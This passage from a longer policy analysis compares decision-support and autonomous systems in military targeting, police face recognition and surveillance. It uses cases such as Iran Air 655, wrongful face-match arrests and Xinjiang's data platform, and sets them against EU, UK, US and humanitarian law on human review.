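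The ship carried Aegis, which ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. In this case, the captain gave the order to fire. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wrote that the captain had less than five minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that the military also used, was heading towards the ship and did not answer its warnings.

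Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but a member of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The crew had also picked up a transponder signal associated with Iranian F-14s. It may have come from another aircraft, because the device kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield until someone manually moved its range setting. The design of the system therefore contributed to the mistake. Crowe recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that engineers adapt the displays for rapid decisions.

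Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes further than Crowe's review. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement.

It is also uncertain whether the misread altitude determined the captain's decision. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, and Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone was decisive. But Crowe was not a neutral judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the investigation found both claims wrong.

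If Aegis had been set to fire automatically, the passengers would have survived only under some rules. Under a rule to shoot at unidentified aircraft descending towards the ship, it would have held fire, because it had the altitude right. But it would have destroyed the airliner under a rule to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, even if no one had misread the data.

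People do sometimes catch a machine's error under great pressure. CNAS recounts how a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm. Petrov could check the warning against his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which didn't depend on the satellites. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less independent knowledge with which to check the symbol on its screen.

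### Following a target and choosing one

Many weapons steer themselves without choosing what to attack. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that guides itself after launch. A soldier picks a tank, and the missile follows it. The missile does not search for another target, even if the soldier has picked the wrong vehicle. The table separates this kind of homing from target selection.

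| Weapon | What people choose | What the weapon does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Javelin | One particular tank | Follows that tank |
| Drone with terminal guidance | One particular vehicle on the video feed | Follows that vehicle after the radio link fails |
| Harpy | An area and the kinds of radar to attack | Finds a radar and dives into it |
| Patriot in automatic mode | The location, the time and the classes of target | Detects, classifies and fires at individual objects |

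A homing weapon can end up selecting a target by accident. In Hawley's account, the interceptor that killed White was meant to home in on a missile that other radars had already picked out. There was no missile, so its seeker locked onto an aircraft that nobody had chosen.

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition. Its operators send it to an area, where it circles and searches for enemy radar signals. When it detects one that matches its target profile, it dives at the transmitter without an operator approving the attack. ARI counts munitions of this class among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, alongside the Phalanx and the Patriot. Unlike an air-defence gun, which waits for something to approach what it guards, a Harpy searches for targets over territory its operators may be unable to see.

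A radar signal is a fairly distinctive target profile. A farmer carrying a pipe does not emit one, so the Harpy is unlikely to identify him as a target. But the signal does not show who is near the transmitter. If the enemy parks a radar truck beside a block of flats after the launch, a correct match can still kill the residents. The people who launch a Harpy therefore have to judge in advance what is likely to be near any radar in the area during its flight.

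### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. News reports in 2021 suggested that it had carried out the first attack in which a machine hunted people by itself. The news reports relied on *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), which contains the UN panel's final report to the Security Council.

The evidence in that report is much weaker than the headlines suggested. The report describes how forces of the UN-recognised government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya in 2020. It says the troops were attacked by uncrewed combat aircraft or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, but doesn't establish which of them hit what. It adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. This describes how the weapons were set up, but doesn't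 show that a Kargu-2 selected a particular person or vehicle, and the report doesn't attribute any specific death to such an attack.

The panel was monitoring sanctions, including an arms embargo, so the weapon's transfer into Libya mattered much more than which mode its operators had used. To find out whether a Kargu-2 chose its own target, investigators would need its flight data or a reliable account from the people who launched it.

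### Drones in Ukraine

By 2026, software was helping with many drone attacks in Ukraine, but people still typically made the decision to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine. A typical mission still involves a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

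Terminal guidance, or "last mile targeting", leaves the decision with the commander as long as the software keeps tracking the vehicle that the pilot marked. The earlier the link to the pilot fails, the more can go wrong if the software loses that vehicle. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and little usually changes in that time. If jamming starts 10 kilometres out, the drone flies for another six minutes, by which time the tank may have left and an ambulance may have stopped in its place.

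Russia's V2U drone may go further than terminal guidance, but the CSIS paper is inconsistent about how autonomous it is. The paper states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous V2U", but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

The two statements are compatible only if they use different standards. CSIS considers a drone to have genuine onboard autonomy if, given a goal, it plans its route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to strike. A drone could fail that test and still be an autonomous weapon system, which only has to select and engage a target without further intervention. For example, a V2U that attacks a truck it finds along a route its operators planned would be an autonomous weapon system. But the paper does not explain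 the difference, and the second statement supports its argument that the United States should start experimenting at once. It also gives no figures for how many attacks the V2U has made, or in how many of them it picked the target. It is reasonable to conclude that Russia is using a drone designed to find targets by itself, but not that such drones account for a large share of its attacks.

### Why armed forces want automatic fire

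Jamming is the most obvious reason to let a machine find its own target. CSIS points out that most uncrewed systems become useless when they lose contact with their operators. Homing on a target that a person has already chosen solves much of this problem when the interruption is short. Only longer interruptions create a strong reason to let the machine find the target.

A saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle, is a better argument for automatic selection. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities, an average of nearly 180 a day. They arrive unevenly, so an operator may face far more at once than anyone could check, and may let some through by trying to check each one. Hawley criticizes the Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against many ballistic missiles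 at once.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept this use. *Meaning-less Human Control* cites the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to leave people in meaningful control because they target munitions, work in fairly controlled environments and let a person override them. The study objects that air defence has already set a low standard for human control without any public debate. It argues that when time is short, even a requirement for approval can become a brief chance to veto. The Patriot's record supports part of this objection. Its crews also believed they were firing only at munitions, and three airmen died because the identification was wrong.

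Armed forces also have too few operators. A typical first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching its camera feed, needs three to six people to hit a target, according to CSIS. A unit of 60 people can therefore run only 10 to 20 such missions at a time. If one person could supervise ten drones, the same unit could have 600 in the air. But each supervisor could give each drone only a tenth of their attention, and several might reach their targets in the same minute. Waiting for approval would waste most of the gain, so armed forces would face strong pressure to let the drones attack unless someone objected.

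The United States is creating a headquarters to expand its use of such systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants it operating by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress to set it up as planned. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

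The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. These can include drones that people steer the whole time, so despite its name, the command is not necessarily for weapons that choose their own targets. But if it buys drones much faster than the services can train people to fly them, commanders will have to leave some on the ground or let each operator supervise more of them.

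## How does the distinction work in surveillance and policing?

Police, border agencies and private security staff also use both systems that recommend and systems that act, but the action is usually a stop, an arrest or a refusal of entry. The software mostly compares camera images, such as those of a face or a number plate, with a stored list. European law uses the term "remote biometric identification" for recognising people by their faces or other bodily features without their active involvement.

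### Four designs

| Design | What the software does | What a person does before anything happens | What happens to the person matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search after a crime | Ranks stored photos by their resemblance to a picture of the suspect | A detective picks a candidate and may ask a judge for a warrant | Investigation, and possibly arrest weeks later |
| Live face alert | Compares passers-by with a watch list and alerts officers nearby | An officer decides whether to approach | A stop, questions and perhaps a search |
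| Number-plate alert | Reads plates and compares them with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles | An officer decides whether to pull the car over | A traffic stop, sometimes at gunpoint |
| Automatic gate or account block | Compares a face, document or name with a record and refuses access | Nothing | The person cannot enter, travel or use the account until someone lifts the block |

The first three designs are decision support, and only the last acts by itself, but the harm from a mistake does not rise steadily with the degree of autonomy. An airport gate that fails to match a traveller with her passport photo usually sends her to a staffed desk, which delays her by a few minutes. Innocent people have spent months in jail because of mistaken face searches, which only recommend possible matches. One likely reason is that agencies tend to automate decisions that are easy to reverse. An automated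 block can still be serious if no staff are available to correct it, for example when software freezes someone's only bank account on a Friday evening.

The designs also differ in how long a person has to check a match. A detective with a list of faces has days, while an officer standing 40 metres beyond a live camera has about half a minute before the flagged person walks past. As with the imagined army's nominations, most live alerts may be wrong even if the software is very accurate, because few passers-by are on any watch list. If a camera scans 20,000 people, one of whom is wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, about two of its three alerts are false.

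From 2012 to 2020, staff at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid received live alerts from face recognition software. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the software wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted some of them, expelled others and searched an 11-year-old girl.

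A correct review does not help if its result does not reach the person who acts. The OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) includes a case in the Baltimore area in which camera software mistook a student's packet of crisps for a gun. According to the school authorities, security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal still reported it to the school's police officer, and armed police handcuffed the student.

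Number-plate alerts can fail because the camera misreads the plate. In San Francisco in 2009, a camera misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and matched her burgundy Lexus with a stolen grey truck. Officers stopped her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unreasonable. Alerts can also fail when the camera reads the plate correctly. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police drew guns on Brittney Gilliam and made the girls in her car lie face down on the ground because her SUV had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

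A few seconds of checking would have been enough in both cases. The officers could see the vehicle's colour and type without relying on the plate reader. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing comparable to look at.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), lists 14 people whom American police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false face match, the first in February 2019. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, so the known total is at least 15. In many of these cases, officers could easily have discovered the mistake. In the table, the entry on the suspect's employer comes from Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*, and the rest comes from Yu and Wessler.

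| Person arrested | Police force and year of arrest | What officers could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results, which they did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His arms, which were covered in tattoos |
| Kimberlee Williams | Arrested in Oklahoma on Maryland warrants, 2021 | Whether she had ever been to Maryland |
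| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Whether the suspect was eight months pregnant, as she was |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | His height and weight (he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier), and the suspect's employer, Amazon |

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a machine's suggestion can come to look like a fact. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from such software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county. Detectives compared the picture with a photo of Williams, thought they looked alike, and obtained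 warrants, and she spent six months in jail.

The detectives did look at the match themselves, but this was a poor check, because a reviewer who only compares the faces repeats the test the software has already applied. Face search software finds the most similar faces in a database, so an innocent person near the top of the list will usually resemble the suspect. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and a larger database is more likely to contain an innocent person who looks very similar.

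Witnesses face the same difficulty. In at least seven of the cases, police took a face match straight to a photo line-up. The software had chosen only one person in each line-up for resembling the culprit, and the witness picked that person. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses identified Robert Dillon in this way, and that police cited those identifications to rebut the claim that they had relied on face recognition alone. But the witnesses' choices were not independent of the software's match.

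Judges are meant to provide a further check when they issue warrants, but a judge knows only what the application contains. Yu and Wessler write that Maryland police concealed their use of face recognition from the court. A judge who doesn't know that a name came from software has no reason to ask how large the database was.

Fifteen cases do not provide an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches American police have run, how many false matches detectives rejected, or how many innocent people pleaded guilty or never learned why police had suspected them. Biometric Update reports that a New York police spokesman denied that the department had made any false arrests based on face matches. The dispute is partly about what "based on" means, since a person nearly always signs off between the match and the arrest.

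### The Detroit settlement

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020 after a false face recognition match. He sued, and the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* summarises his claims that a detective misled the judge by omitting information from the warrant application and that the city had no face recognition policy or training in the technology's dangers. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change its procedures.

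WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition* reports that police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up based on a match without independent evidence. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires examiners and investigators to fill in report forms for every search. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence, and that a federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

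Detroit had already tried adding reviewers. The police department told Michigan Public that after Williams's arrest it had created a policy with three independent sign-offs. If it did so promptly, the sign-offs were in place when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. The settlement goes further by specifying what kind of evidence the police need, not only how many people have to agree. Three examiners can correctly agree that two faces look alike and still have no way to tell from the photos that the suspect was somewhere else.

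The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that the city's searches have fallen by 91% since 2023. Fewer searches produce fewer false candidates, even if reviewers are no better at rejecting them. An absence of new wrongful arrests would therefore not by itself show that the evidence rules work.

### The lists in Xinjiang

The police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, have a data system called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform, which combines records about residents and sends local authorities lists of people to investigate. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published leaked documents about it as part of the "China Cables". Linguists and other experts verified the documents for ICIJ. The Chinese government denied that any orders for "so-called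 'detention camps'" existed.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform notified local governments of 24,412 "suspicious persons", and the bulletin records what officials did about them.

| Outcome | People | Share of those listed |
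|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome stated | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" was the official name for internment in camps. Excluding people they could not yet detain, officials confined 87% of the remaining 18,904 and placed another 11% under surveillance. At most 419 people, about 2%, could have been cleared. This figure is approximate because the prefectures' totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the stated total.

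The people on the lists had not necessarily done anything suspicious in the ordinary sense. The Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) reports a search that found at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times since September 2015. The software may have counted the accounts perfectly, but its target profile was flawed, as Lavender's was when its engineers included civil defence workers among their examples of fighters.

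The bulletin told officials to visit homes, question people and investigate thoroughly, so on paper this was not hasty approval. But it described anyone who was hard to check as a greater danger, and criticized "mediocre handling" where officials had not followed up. It also based people's treatment on the labels the platform had given them, with harsher measures for those with several labels. The officials' task was mainly to find people and decide what to do with them. Public officials who were themselves checked and found to pose no problem could get out of this by clearing matters with their employer and signing a guarantee. For most others, a longer review would have given officials more time to find them.

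### European law on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a rule on automation that could cover some of these systems. Article 22 applies if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.
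3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such decisions are forbidden unless an exception applies. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law permits it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* adds that the prohibition applies even if the person does not invoke it.

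An organization can try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

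The court gave two main reasons. If a score were only preparation for someone else's decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation from anyone, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, because the agency could say that it had made no decision and the bank generally would not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

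The judgment also depended on the finding, by the German court that referred the case, that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this factual finding makes the score a decision. The same score might not be a decision if the bank often ignored it.

The SCHUFA judgment does not automatically apply to policing. When police process data to investigate crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of that directive also forbids solely automated decisions with adverse legal or similarly significant effects, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A court could well interpret "decision" the same way under the directive, but the SCHUFA judgment did not settle that question.

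The European Commission has also proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be written as a prohibition with exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change.

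### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, including several kinds of police surveillance. The summary below follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Commission's official versions of *Article 14* and *Article 26*. The dates come from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Rule | Applies from |
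|---|---|
| Police may use live biometric identification in public only for listed purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need authorisation beforehand | 2 February 2025 |
| No decision with an adverse legal effect may rest solely on the output of live identification | 2 February 2025 |
| Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
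| At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
| No adverse legal decision by police may rest solely on a face search after the event | 2 December 2027 |

The last two rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. If a police force puts a face search system into service before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, these two rules need not apply to it until 2 August 2030.

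The two-person rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, who are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Where the rule does apply, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

This rule would probably have helped Kimberlee Williams little, because two trained people could have compared the photos separately, agreed that they looked alike, and recorded it. The ban on relying "solely" on the output might have helped more if courts read it as requiring information from another source, which would bring it close to the Detroit rule. The ban is easy to satisfy if they count a detective's glance at the same two photos as an additional basis.

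For searches after the event, the Act normally requires police to ask a judge or a similar authority for permission within 48 hours. But it exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption appears to cover the most common kind of search, in which a detective tries to identify an unknown thief from a picture. Searches of this kind led to most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States.

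Under the Act, a system in a listed high-risk area can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a supplier of personal risk scores cannot avoid the duties with the argument that SCHUFA lost, that a score is only preparation for a decision.

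The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could build a system like Lavender from surveillance data without the Act applying to it. A security service could do the same with a platform like Xinjiang's if it used the platform only for national security. Human rights law and national law would still apply, and some AI companies restrict mass surveillance in their contracts. If the police began using the same software for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

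### Britain and the United States

British judges considered human review of live facial recognition alerts in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought against South Wales Police. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used the technology unlawfully. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. The force had also done a deficient data protection assessment and had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

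South Wales Police had stressed that nobody acted on a match until two people, at least one of them an officer, had agreed with it. The court held that this did not fulfil the force's duty to look into bias, and noted that people also misidentify faces. The reasoning applies beyond discrimination law. If software flags innocent black passers-by at twice the rate of innocent white ones, and reviewers reject 80% of false alerts in both groups, the police will still stop innocent black people at twice the rate. Bridges lost on another point because the court accepted that the interference with his privacy had been proportionate.

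The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed Britain's rules on automated decisions, both in general and for the police. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act relaxes the old restrictions for many decisions but keeps tighter ones for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police face recognition.

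Requiring "meaningful" involvement is a better test than requiring only that a person be present, because it depends on what the reviewer does, but the word is vague. If an officer spends two minutes comparing the software's two photos and has no other information, a court would have to decide whether that involvement is meaningful.

The United States relies more on rules about evidence. The Fourth Amendment to its constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and police need probable cause to arrest someone. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective whose face match had led to his arrest for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He denied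 the detective immunity at this stage and found good reason to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling doesn't settle whether the detective is liable, and other courts need not follow it. But it shows that the constitution can apply to the use of a system that only recommends, because the court asks what evidence the officer had, whatever the machine's degree of autonomy. Other suits are pending. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that Angela Lipps is seeking $10 million after US marshals arrested her in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. In Reno, Nevada, an officer relied on a match from a private security system, and the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition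 arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

Local rules vary widely. Yu and Wessler count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that have banned police face recognition altogether. Indiana has put a protection similar to Detroit's into state law, and a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Written policies alone seem to offer less protection. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department that arrested him already had a policy of treating a match as a lead that could not establish identity by itself.

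### Should a recommendation that is nearly always followed count as a decision?

SCHUFA suggests a general rule that the law should treat a recommendation as a decision if people nearly always follow it. The rule is attractive because an agency could not escape the rules on automation by paying someone to click "approve". The authorities in Xinjiang took some measure against 98% of the listed people they could reach, so the rule would treat the platform's lists as decisions, which seems right.

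The rule would also put a duty to explain on whoever understands the system. Nobody told the detectives who pursued Kimberlee Williams how the search had been done, so they could not have explained it to her, just as the bank could not explain a SCHUFA score.

The share of recommendations that people follow is a poor measure of how well they check them. Suppose two police units each receive 1,000 live alerts and act on 950. In the first unit, 50 alerts are false and the officers reject exactly those 50. In the second, 500 are false and the officers reject 50 of them, so they stop 450 innocent people. Both units follow the software 95% of the time, but the first rejects all of its false alerts (a catch rate of 100%) and the second rejects only 10%. A rule that penalised units for following 95% of alerts would treat the two alike, even though the first unit's rate is high because its software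 is accurate.

Such a rule would also miss most of the wrongful arrests. A face search may return 100 candidates, and the detective may discard 99 and arrest one. That person would never have come to her attention without the software, even though rejecting 99% of its suggestions looks like independent judgement. SCHUFA's phrase, "draws strongly", fits this case better than a count of approvals because it can include how much the final choice depended on the software.

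An agency could also manipulate the figure. If the law treated a system as automated once people followed more than 90% of its alerts, a supervisor could have officers reject one alert in eight at random. The system would then fall outside the rule, but the officers would be no better at telling guilty people from innocent ones.

Suppliers can also reasonably complain that whether their product makes decisions would depend on their customers' habits, which they may not know and which can change. A cautious police force might start to trust its software after a year without obvious errors, and the software's legal status would then change even though nobody had changed the code.

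Even a correct classification may achieve little by itself. Under both the GDPR and the police directive, a law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards, and the minimum safeguard for police decisions is human intervention. A wrongly arrested person could demand that someone review the match, but the reviewer might compare the same two photos.

Despite these objections, how often people follow a system still matters, though a high rate would work better as a reason to investigate than as a definition. If officers nearly always follow the software when its output counts against someone, the law could presume that the software is deciding unless the police show that their reviewers catch errors. They could show this by testing reviewers with known false matches, or by recording what evidence besides the match each officer relied on. Police can produce such evidence more easily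 than armies can, because people they wrongly stop can often prove who they are.

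## How does the law of armed conflict treat the two kinds of system?

International humanitarian law has no treaty rule specifically for AI decision support or for autonomous weapons in general, whereas European privacy law has a special rule for decisions based solely on automated processing. The closest treaty rules are those on mines, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted sea mines in 1907, and most agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but those treaties do not cover loitering munitions.

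For other systems, the general rules on attacks apply. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the expert group in Geneva, states that these rules impose duties on combatants and parties to a conflict, not on machines, and the ICRC agrees. A commander therefore cannot defend an unlawful attack by pointing out that software chose the target. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to help them fulfil their legal duties and that this reliance has limits, but where those limits lie is disputed.

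The American paper distinguishes three uses of autonomy. A missile may guide itself to a target that its operator has picked, which barely changes the legal analysis. A machine may inform a person's decision about what to attack, or it may attack targets that nobody knew of when they switched it on. In a later submission, the United States rejected definitions based on "levels" of autonomy because, in its view, the most important issue is that people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets.

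### Article 57

The main rule on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, counts these precautions among the rules that bind all states as customary law. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must

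1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective,
2. take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and
3. refrain from the attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

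"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the duty varies with the time, equipment and information that the attackers have. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) explains that Article 57 obliges an army to use the most effective means reasonably available to it, and to get more information if it is in doubt. Mere suspicion is not enough, and if time passes between the planning and the attack, the attackers have to update what they know. The article does not oblige an army to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment or to be right every time.

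Quéguiner criticises American attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003 for failing this test. The forces tracked their targets by intercepting satellite phones, reportedly without knowing for certain who was in the building. A traced phone may have passed to someone else, and Israeli officers described the same weakness in Lavender.

Because the standard depends on what is available, new software can raise it. An army with a program that can compare every target with last week's satellite images in a few minutes cannot easily argue that the comparison was not feasible. An army may therefore be at fault under the law for using too little automation as well as too much.

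The phrase "those who plan or decide" also covers a wide range of people. Jensen recounts that at the protocol's drafting conference, the Swiss delegation feared the phrase would burden junior officers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors, but a large majority wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat. In an army that uses software to nominate targets, the phrase could include both the analyst who approves a name and the officer who set the score that puts someone on the list.

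### The farmer and the munition

Suppose a loitering munition kills a farmer because it mistakes his irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher. Nobody decided to attack him in particular, so the legal analysis depends largely on whether the people who launched the munition could foresee that it might strike someone like him and whether they limited its use accordingly.

The ICRC holds that, before activating the weapon, users must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They must understand its sensors and target profile, including how darkness, weather or enemy deception might affect them. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it. On farmland in the irrigation season, for example, users could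 easily foresee that a man carrying a long pipe might do so.

Limits on area and duration make this assessment more manageable because they greatly reduce what can happen that the commander failed to foresee. Suppose that in each square kilometre, three civilians an hour carry something long and thin, and that the software mistakes one in 20 of them for a fighter. A munition that searches four square kilometres for two hours would come across about 24 such people, with roughly a 70% chance of at least one false match. If the commander restricts the search to half a square kilometre and ten minutes, the chance drops to about 1%, even though the software is no more accurate.

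A judgement made at launch can also go out of date. The risk is lowest with tanks, warships, military radars and other objects that are military by nature, because their status rarely changes. A civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, and to a sensor it may look the same as a lorry full of fleeing families. A person's status can change in seconds. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless, but a soldier laying down a rifle may move much like one about to aim it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of violating the law.

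An attacker must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a fighter. When the farmer puts the pipe down and connects it to a pump, this becomes apparent only if someone is watching. If the munition has no radio link, nobody sees him do it, and nobody could stop the attack anyway. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel would then give armies a reason to choose weapons that send back no information.

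The ICRC rejects that reading. It argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the commander could have used a munition that sent back pictures and waited for approval, Article 57 may have required him to use it. A device that deactivates the munition after a set time is useful but does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

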